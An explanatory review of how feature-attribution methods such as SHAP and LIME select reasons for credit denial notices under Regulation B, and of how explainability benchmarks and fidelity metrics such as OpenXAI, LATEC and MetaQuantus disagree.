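The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The official commentary on the regulation, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one that seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. The law therefore requires fidelity, so reasons that merely sound sensible are not enough.

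The commentary is less strict about form. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. One method in the commentary finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for credit history and 20 for income. People who only just passed average 25 and 30 on these factors, and all applicants average 28 and 40. The applicant's larger gap is in credit history under the first method (15 points against 10) but in income under the second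 (20 against 18). The commentary allows either method, as well as others that give substantially similar results.

In 2022 the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It told lenders to check the accuracy of their explanation methods but did not specify how. The CFPB withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but as Shanklin and colleagues explain, the duty did not change. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory effects, from Regulation B but left the notice requirements in place.

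Denial notices are mainly meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, by requiring them to state their grounds, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot errors in their records. A list of reasons can serve one purpose better than the other.

### The FinRegLab study

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well commercial tools find the reasons for credit denials. They worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of the companies took part in the work on denials, and five of them gave reasons. The researchers added four open-source tools, making nine sets of reasons in all. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so the study compares types of tool rather than products.

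The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict whether an applicant would default within two years of opening a card. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features each. The two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used all 652.

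Each tool had to name four reasons for each of 3,000 applicants whom XGBoost gave more than a 10% chance of default, which the study treated as the limit for approval. The tools fell into three groups:

- Four used signed SHAP, meaning that they named the features with the largest positive SHAP values, those that did most to raise the predicted risk.
- Two used absolute SHAP, which ranks features by the size of their SHAP values and ignores the sign.
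- Three used LIME.

The sign of a SHAP value matters in a denial notice. If a lender refuses someone despite a very long credit history, the history may have a large negative SHAP value because it lowered the predicted risk. Ranking factors by absolute SHAP value could still put it among the four reasons for denial. Since the notice can say only "length of credit history", the applicant might never learn that this factor had helped.

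The study covers only part of the process of producing a real denial notice. Lenders also translate technical features into standard phrases, called reason codes, and this translation can make a notice misleading even when the list of features is accurate. Blattner and Spiess couldn't test this step, partly because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies.

### Two fidelity tests, two rankings

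The nearest-neighbour test looks for another applicant who closely resembles the refused one on the four features named as reasons. If those features explain the denial, the model should usually refuse the look-alike too. A lower share of accepted look-alikes therefore indicates better fidelity.

The perturbation test changes the four features and measures how far the predicted risk of default falls. It moves each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the direction the tool reported as favourable, without going beyond the values in the data. The main version always flips yes-or-no features, even if this makes the applicant look worse, and changes categorical features at random. Blattner and Spiess also ran a version that allowed only favourable changes and got similar results.

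The researchers had no ground truth, so they compared the tools with two benchmarks. One used four features chosen at random. The other replaced each named feature with the feature most closely correlated with it, to test whether a tool could distinguish an important feature from a closely correlated one. Both benchmarks used SHAP, one of the methods under test, to determine which direction of change was favourable.

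These are the average results for signed SHAP, LIME and random features:

| Model | Reasons from | Look-alikes accepted | Change in predicted default, percentage points | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Signed SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex | Random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic | Signed SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
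| Logistic | Random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP clearly did best on both tests. All four signed SHAP tools beat both benchmarks. LIME did little better than random features on the nearest-neighbour test, and on the perturbation test it beat each benchmark in only 56% of cases. Absolute SHAP came in between, with 15% to 24% of look-alikes accepted. Switching between signed and absolute values changes only one setting, but it had a large effect on fidelity here.

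On the logistic model, the two tests ranked SHAP and LIME in opposite orders. LIME had twice as many accepted look-alikes as SHAP, but changing the reasons it gave lowered the predicted risk by an average of 12 points, compared with 7 for signed SHAP. These averages cover only four SHAP tools and three LIME tools, and the individual results overlap, with falls of 1 to 17 points for signed SHAP and 4 to 19 for LIME.

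Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME did better on the logistic model because it relies on a linear approximation. That reliance probably also explains the reversal. Suppose a linear risk score rises by 3 points for every standard deviation of card balance and by 1 point for every standard deviation of late payments. An applicant has an average balance but is four standard deviations above average on late payments. SHAP assigns 0 to the balance and 4 to the late payments, while LIME assigns roughly the slopes, 3 and 1.

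The perturbation test moves each feature by one standard deviation, so it favours the balance, which lowers the score by 3 points instead of 1. The nearest-neighbour test favours the late payments, because the lender would accept many people with an average balance but refuse most people with this many late payments. For a denial notice, late payments are surely the better reason, because the applicant's balance is ordinary. Both methods in the Regulation B commentary also compare the applicant with an average. LIME's better result on the perturbation test is therefore weak evidence that it finds better reasons for a notice.

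But the nearest-neighbour test can miss cases where a tool names a factor the model doesn't use. In the earlier example of two credit bureaus that always agree, the lender's model uses only the first bureau's report. A tool that named the second report would find the same look-alikes and get the same score as one that named the first, but the notice would then list a factor the lender never scored. The perturbation test would catch the error, because changing the second report alone has no effect. A lender therefore needs a tool that passes both tests.

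Even with the best tool, improving the features named as reasons got only 15% of applicants approved on the complex models. The reasons could still be correct. The researchers drew applicants at random from everyone above the limit, including some far above it. A model with 652 features also spreads its weight over many related ones, such as payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late. The test changes only one of these, while someone who started paying on time would eventually improve them all.

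FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some techniques gave reliable information about the models, but none did best on every regulatory task. The study also covered discrimination and risk management, but results for the logistic model show that rankings can change even within one task.

### How far different methods agree

An applicant may get different reasons from two lenders, or from two tools at the same lender. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and used their answers to develop measures of such differences. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Most considered two explanations to disagree if they differed in their top features (84%), the signs of those features (76%) or their order (72%). All but one thought attribution numbers from different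 methods were not comparable.

The simplest of their six measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Here *T*ₐ and *T*_b are the two sets of top features. Suppose one explanation of a denial lists bankruptcy (+), loan length (+) and savings (−), in that order, where a plus sign means that the feature counted towards denial. Another lists bankruptcy (−), savings (−) and loan length (+). The six measures give very different results:

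| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features on both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | features on both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | features on both lists in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the order of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.67 |

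A notice that only names factors would list the same ones for both explanations, in a different order. The applicant couldn't tell that the explanations contradict each other about the bankruptcy.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on data that included German Credit and COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This suggests that part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, since the first pair reports slopes and the second also accounts for the feature's value. Disagreement was generally greater for German Credit, with 20 features, than for COMPAS, with seven.

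The number of features also affects how much agreement to expect by chance. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. A score of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance for COMPAS, but well above chance for the top four of 652 features.

In a separate survey, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 67% of the time when it was one of the two. The reasons for their choices included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows which explanation is accurate for a given model.

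Blattner and Spiess measured agreement by counting how many of the four reasons two tools shared, which is feature agreement multiplied by four. They then repeated the count after grouping related features, either into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, or into four product types, including mortgages and credit cards.

| Pairs of tools | Logistic model | Complex models | Complex, 14 kinds of information | Complex, four product types |
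|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signed SHAP | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| Both LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Two lists of four features chosen at random would share an average of 0.36 features on the logistic model and 0.02 on the complex ones, so even the LIME tools agreed more than they would by chance. But two lenders using different LIME tools on the same complex model would usually give an applicant entirely different reasons.

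Only the coarsest grouping supports Blattner and Spiess's claim that grouping resolves most of the disagreement among the high-fidelity tools. On the complex models, two signed SHAP tools disagreed on an average of 2.21 of their four reasons. Grouping by kind of information reduced this to 1.75, about a fifth less, and a finer grouping with 56 categories reduced it to 1.87. Only grouping by the four product types removed more than half of the disagreement. With so few categories, two lists will often match by chance, and "credit card" would also be a useless reason in a notice.

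They also checked whether the tools had picked closely correlated features. On the complex models, the average correlation between the reasons from two signed SHAP tools was 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for two LIME tools. Some of the disagreement between the signed SHAP tools was therefore a choice between features that were close substitutes for each other.

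The tools with the best fidelity also agreed the most, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because all four signed SHAP tools used some version of the same method and would share its mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes how to produce agreement deliberately, by making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals in training a model. This could spare a lender some conflicting explanations, but it changes the model being explained, and the methods might then agree on a wrong explanation.

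For the same applicants, the reasons signed SHAP produced for XGBoost and for the large neural network overlapped by only 30%. Blattner and Spiess don't treat this as a fault, because two lenders with different models can give different reasons and both be right.

### From reasons to a route to approval

The law doesn't require a notice to tell applicants how to get approved, but many people would like it to. So Blattner and Spiess also asked the companies to find changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year, ideally no more than four per person. The companies were told which features could change in that time, in which direction, and by how much they usually did. Some started with the features with the highest SHAP values and tried different changes, while others used algorithms that searched for a small set of changes.

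| Model | Approved after the changes, average | Approved, most successful tool | Changes per applicant, most successful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| XGBoost | 36% | 98% | 235 |
| Large neural network | 27% | 73% | 538 |

The most successful tool on the logistic model needed only four changes per person, but 52% of those changes were larger than any seen over a year in the data. On the complex models, the most successful tools needed hundreds of changes, too many for any applicant to use as advice.

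The recommended changes often overlapped little with the reasons for denial. On the complex models, the two lists typically shared one feature out of four, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. On XGBoost, different companies' recommendations for the same applicant had nothing in common in 88% of comparisons. The tools weren't necessarily wrong, since many different sets of changes may lead to approval. But an applicant who treats the reasons in a denial notice as a plan for approval may work on the wrong things.

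A tool also can't predict what will happen when someone follows its advice. An applicant told to reduce a card balance might pay it off with a personal loan, which would worsen another feature. To predict the combined effect, the lender would need to know how a change in behaviour affects all the features, and the credit model doesn't contain this information.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The lender first combines closely related features into factors and chooses an approved profile as a reference. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability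 of default.

Grouping related factors can change which reasons a notice gives. In an example with simulated data, the model gave one applicant an 86% chance of default. The largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85), the total amount past due (1.71) and a short credit history (1.57). A notice with two reasons would have named late payments twice and left out the credit history. Nair and colleagues combined three measures of late payment into one factor before calculating the contributions. That factor received 4.48 and the credit history 1.79, so a notice with two reasons would include both.

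The three measures totaled 4.55 before grouping, slightly more than the 4.48 they received as one factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* explains that a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its features' values. A lender therefore can't get the correct result by adding up the output of ordinary SHAP software. The paper also notes that grouping loses detail. An applicant told that the main factor is "revolving credit" doesn't learn whether the problem is high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit.

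The lender also has to choose the reference. Nair and colleagues' example uses a profile with a 1.6% predicted risk of default, although the limit for approval was 25%. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the limit suits a notice better, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the methods in the Regulation B commentary also uses applicants who only just passed. The procedure allows a reference close to the limit but doesn't require one, so the legal setting helps the lender choose.

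The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
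| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley rule divides the joint effect equally, so a notice that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, even though one purpose of the notice is to help people find errors.

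One argument for dividing the joint effect is that the Shapley shares add up to 9.5, the full difference between the applicant and the reference. The falls in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. If a principal reason is a factor responsible for a large share of the difference, the Shapley rule is a sensible way to find it. Regulation B doesn't specify whether "principal" has this meaning.

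Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which either of two factors is enough to trigger the whole penalty, like the two bankruptcy reports in the earlier example. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so this ranking would give neither any weight.

The rule has a drawback even in the first example. It would name the short credit history and the high credit use, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because correcting either one already removes their joint effect. Correcting missed payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5, and correcting missed payments and one of the two interacting factors lowers them by 7, the most of any pair. The notice would name a different pair of reasons depending on whether the lender chooses reasons by Shapley share,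 by the effect of correcting each factor alone, or by the effect of correcting both factors together.

A lender could treat the interacting factors as one, as Nair and colleagues do with correlated features. The combined factor would get a share of 4 and come first in the notice. It would also get 4 in the opposite case if the penalty were the same size. But the applicant would need to correct only one of the two factors in one case and both in the other. A notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so the wording could be identical in both cases.

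## Public benchmark suites and the disagreement between metrics

The choice of data, model, metric and settings can determine which explanation method scores best. A benchmark suite fixes these choices for everyone, so that results are comparable and developers can't pick a favourable test. But the choices can still favour some methods, and researchers who ran the largest comparisons found that their metrics often disagreed.

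### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark suite for tabular data. It contains seven public data sets, including German Credit, COMPAS and HELOC (9,871 credit records), and one artificial data set. Each comes with a trained logistic regression and neural network, so researchers can compare explanation methods on the same models. The suite specifies eleven metrics, eight for fidelity and three for relative stability, and has public leaderboards where developers can submit new methods.

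The artificial data come from a generator called SynthGauss, which is meant to ensure that the planted answer is also the correct explanation of the model. If other features are correlated with those that determine the labels, an accurate model may use them instead, and the test would mark an accurate explanation as wrong. SynthGauss avoids this by placing the data in well-separated clusters and making the features independent within each one. It randomly selects which features matter in each cluster (a quarter of them on average) and how strongly. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model for such data follows the planted answer in each cluster.

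This guarantee applies to the model's behaviour inside a cluster. The model must also work out which cluster a point belongs to, using features whose typical values differ between clusters. The planted answer may omit those features. A method that compares the point with the average of the whole data set could reasonably credit them, but the test would count this as a mistake.

Two of the fidelity metrics need no planted answer. They add a little random noise to some of the features and measure how much the model's predicted probability *f* changes. Let *T* be the *k* features with the highest attributions, let ε_T be noise on those features only, and let ε_rest be noise on all the others. Then

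$$\text{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_T)|\,\bigr]$$

$$\text{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_{\text{rest}})|\,\bigr]$$

PGI, the prediction gap on important features, should be high, and PGU, the gap on unimportant features, should be low. OpenXAI computes both for every possible *k* and reports the area under the curve.

For logistic regressions, OpenXAI also treats the model's coefficients as ground truth. These are some of the results, where the rank correlation measures agreement with the coefficients:

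| Method | Rank correlation, HELOC | PGI, HELOC | Rank correlation, Adult Income | PGI, Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.876 | 0.126 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.062 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.319 | 0.062 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

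SHAP's PGI on HELOC is only slightly better than that of random attributions, although signed SHAP did best on the complex models in the FinRegLab study. SHAP's poor results are largely due to how the correct answer is defined. A coefficient is a slope, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from the reference. The plain gradient is certain to rank the features perfectly if the coefficients are the ground truth, and SHAP would have the same advantage if the ground truth were the slope times the distance from the average. PGI and PGU also favour slopes, because adding a little noise to a feature mainly tests how steeply the score changes.

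Scores also depend on small details of the software. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies its averaged slopes by the feature's distance from the reference. OpenXAI's version seems to leave this step out. If it included the step, the method would rank these features much as gradient × input does and would not get a perfect score.

The earlier example of an applicant with an average card balance and many late payments shows how the winner can change. One standard deviation of card balance adds 3 points to the risk score and one of late payments adds 1, and the applicant is four standard deviations above average on late payments. One explanation names the balance as the main reason, and another names the late payments. The tester changes only the named feature and measures how far the score moves:

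| Change to the named feature | Balance | Late payments | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in PGI | 0.24 | 0.08 | balance |
| Replace it with the average applicant's value | 0 | 4 | late payments |
| Replace it with an approved applicant's value | 6 | 4 | balance |

The approved applicant in the last row has an average record of late payments and a balance two standard deviations below average. Switching from noise to replacement changes the winner, as does choosing a different reference value.

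OpenXAI's stability results also depend on the settings. SmoothGrad was among the least stable methods there, along with LIME and SHAP. Yet SmoothGrad had done best on two of the three relative stability metrics in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, which shares several authors with OpenXAI. Sampling noise may explain the difference, because it inflates these metrics if SmoothGrad averages too few copies of the input.

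OpenXAI's developers promised regular updates, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboards. PGI and PGU are still in use, and Shanklin and colleagues include both in their 2026 analysis of fidelity metrics. However, Pereira and colleagues omit OpenXAI from their 2026 comparison of five evaluation frameworks.

### Quantus: metrics without a leaderboard

Pereira and colleagues chose Quantus, a software library that had more metrics than any other framework they compared. They count nine metrics of fidelity, four of stability, six that compare a heat map with a marked region, and eight others. Quantus can score any explanation that gives each feature a number, but it has no leaderboard, and users choose the data, model, metrics and settings themselves. They can therefore use it on problems that no suite covers, but two papers can both report "fidelity measured with Quantus"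 after running different tests.

Pereira and colleagues used it to compare LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, on their 32 tabular data sets. One of the fidelity metrics worked only on images, so they reshaped each table row into an image with its features as pixels. They also separated the inputs that all their models classified correctly from those that all of them got wrong, to see whether explanation quality follows predictive performance.

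The data set seemed to matter more, but part of that effect may come from the metrics. The complexity score measures how widely an explanation spreads its attributions, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features. The data sets had between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranges from 1.4 to 7.5. The same score can therefore mean a widely spread explanation on one data set and a concentrated one on another.

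### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a much larger comparison for computer vision. It applies 17 explanation methods to photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). It uses three data sets and three network architectures for each kind of data. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure fidelity, 6 measure stability and 3 measure complexity. LATEC covers 7,560 combinations and includes about 327,000 heat maps.

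Raw scores from different metrics are not comparable, so Klein and colleagues turned them into rankings. These are the ranks of five methods on flat images, out of 17, according to five of the fidelity metrics:

| Method | Region perturbation | IROF | ROAD | Insertion | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ScoreCAM | 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
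| Raw Attention | 13 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 16 |

The first two columns come from similar tests. Region perturbation is the AOPC test, which replaces squares of pixels in order of importance. IROF does much the same with irregular patches that follow the outlines in the image. Yet LRP Attention, a method for transformers, ranks first on one and second to last on the other.

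To measure disagreement more generally, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would. On two-dimensional images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients and two versions of SHAP. For four other methods, including ScoreCAM and gradient × input, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time, because the test used a 10% significance level. Each test covered only three to eleven metrics, so some real agreement may have gone undetected.

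Rankings mostly held when the researchers changed the data set or the architecture within one kind of data, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Rankings often changed between kinds of data. For example, LIME was among the worst methods for fidelity on flat images, but its average rank on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14, was one of the best.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, as a first choice, saying it was consistently among the top methods for fidelity and stability. Their results support this for flat images, but on point clouds its average fidelity rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle. They also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve fidelity, whereas VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad had clearly performed best in ROAR.

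Some of the results in LATEC appear to come from faults in the metrics. On the medical scans, three of the eleven fidelity metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods. That ranking mostly follows the order of the methods in the results table, which suggests that many of the underlying scores were tied or undefined. An average over all eleven metrics counts this ranking three times.

Agreement between metrics does not prove quality either. The three complexity metrics largely agreed, but they rated heat maps from the Grad-CAM family as more complex than most, even though Grad-CAM heat maps usually highlight one compact region. Klein and colleagues point out that all three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are adjacent.

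More recent studies have found similar disagreement elsewhere. *DocXEval* (2026) reports that two fidelity metrics were uncorrelated with all the others in tests on models that read documents. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to language models' written explanations of common-sense answers. The tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

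### Testing the metrics

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to check a metric against, but they can check whether its results are consistent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four heat-map methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images.

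They treated each image as a judge who ranks the heat-map methods, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. The method with the best average may therefore do badly on a given image. The metric may still be sound, since a method may describe the network better on some images than on others.

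The other results are harder to defend. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector scored best with both replacements and gradient × input scored worst. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so it can't be the most faithful method. It probably scored best because it ranks flat areas of colour as unimportant, and replacing those first changes the picture little.

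Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed MetaQuantus, which tests whether a metric is unaffected by trivial changes and responds to disruptive ones. A trivial change adds a little noise to the image or the network's weights without changing the predicted class, while a disruptive change adds enough noise to change it. MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

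The table shows the results for two fidelity metrics on ImageNet. Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order of importance, much like the deletion test. Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of features *S* and calculates

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

which is the correlation between the change in the score and the sum of the attributions φ for the replaced features. The last column shows what a metric that returned random numbers would score on average.

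| Test | Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial change: similar scores | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Trivial change: same ranking of methods | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Disruptive change: different scores | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Disruptive change: lower scores | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In this experiment, Faithfulness Correlation did little better than random numbers at ranking the three explanation methods after a change too small to affect the predicted class. Drawing more random sets of features might make its rankings steadier.

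MetaQuantus also has faults. The first row of the table gives the average *p*-value from a test for a difference between scores before and after the change. If there is no systematic difference, *p*-values average 0.5, so even a good metric with a little random variation will score about 0.5 instead of 1. The fourth row assumes that fidelity should fall after a disruptive change to the network, but an explanation can accurately describe a broken network. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) also assume this in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, where they write that a good method should be faithful to good and bad models alike.

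Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four fidelity metrics on models whose workings they could read directly. They trained decision trees to predict a number from images of circles, squares and crosses, treating each pixel as a feature. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the correct explanation should name the pixels it checked. A good fidelity metric should give this explanation a perfect score. None of the four did, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that current fidelity metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

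However, their perfect explanation may not be perfect in the sense the metrics test. It weights each pixel by how much the tree's question about that pixel helped to separate the training data, whereas the metrics test how much the output for this image depends on the pixel. One of their two data sets also has a black background. When the removal test replaces a black pixel with black, the output stays the same, so the test counts the pixel as unimportant even if the tree used it. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect a difference between what the explanation measures and what the metric tests.

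### Eight versions of fidelity

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is of this kind. They cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr and others, 2023) as one of the papers in which metrics give conflicting results for the same explanation. They then rewrite eight fidelity metrics in a common form with three parts: which inputs the tester compares with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results.

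| Metric | Comparison | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | chosen perturbations | change in score matches the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger changes where attributions are larger | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | score falls | one comparison |
| AOPC | top-ranked features replaced step by step | score falls | mean |
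| PGI | noise on top-ranked features | score changes in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | score stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored step by step | score is high | mean |
| PGU | noise on the other features | score stays the same | mean |

All eight metrics compare an explanation with the model's scores, so Shanklin and colleagues think they share one general idea of fidelity. But that idea is incomplete, because a list of features isn't a definite claim. Its accuracy can be judged only after it is interpreted as one, and each metric uses a different interpretation.

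Their four-feature model shows that this can cause disagreement even without any measurement error. The model's score for the input is 20. Removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points respectively. Three attributions each name their two highest features as the rationale:

| Attribution | Named features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
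|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature on its own. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, while their separate effects add up to only 3, so the third attribution identifies the pair on which the score depends most. Because all these numbers are exact, better software or more samples would not change which attribution scores best on each metric.

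### Bad metrics or different questions?

The four-feature model proves that exact metrics can disagree, but it does not show how much of the disagreement in LATEC or *DocXEval* arises this way. Shanklin and colleagues chose their eight metrics partly for variety, and their framework leaves out tests that retrain the model. They also accept that some choices, such as the reference value, may be part of either the claim or the method of measuring it.

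Repeating the measurement would help to show why two metrics disagree. If they test different claims, the disagreement should remain when the tester draws more samples, changes the random seed or adds trivial noise. If it disappears, at least one metric was too noisy. The near-random ranking by Faithfulness Correlation points to noise, whereas the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the four-feature model does not.

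A tester can also change a detail that shouldn't matter to the claim. For example, the colour that replaces removed pixels usually shouldn't matter when testing whether a network relies on them. When Rong and colleagues switched from a constant colour to the neighbour fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave much more similar rankings. Most of the conflict between those orders therefore seems to have come from the constant fill, though a shared bias towards smooth patches may account for some of the agreement. The edge detector's win also suggests a faulty test, because no sensible definition of fidelity to a network would favour a method that doesn't use the network.

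The most useful test of these metrics would be whether they predict success at tasks. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different but real properties, each should predict success at a different task. Explanations with high comprehensiveness scores might show which evidence a developer has to remove to change a decision, while those that score well on sufficiency might show which evidence is enough to preserve it. A metric that predicts success at no task is probably a bad one, however stable its scores are. Shanklin and colleagues also mention a study that ranks metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. This is a fair minimum requirement, but a metric can meet it and still rank two reasonable methods wrongly.

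Both views seem to be partly right. Some metrics fail to measure what they are meant to measure, and others would still disagree even if they worked perfectly. Averaging them all, as LATEC does with ranks, handles neither problem well, because a faulty metric gets the same weight as a sound one and the average no longer measures any particular property.

### Preventing selective reporting

Which explanation method ranks first depends on the metric. On two-dimensional images in LATEC, at least six of the 17 methods rank first on at least one of the eleven fidelity metrics. The developer of any of these six could test it on all eleven metrics, publish only the best result, and call it the most faithful method available without reporting a false number.

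Klein and colleagues try to prevent this by reporting each method's mean and median rank over all the metrics, and the standard deviation, which shows how much the metrics disagree. They also published all 378,000 scores so others can check whether a conclusion depends on a few of them. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics, testing different replacement values and looking for ways to game a metric. They also object that earlier papers gave only average scores, which hid the large variation between images.

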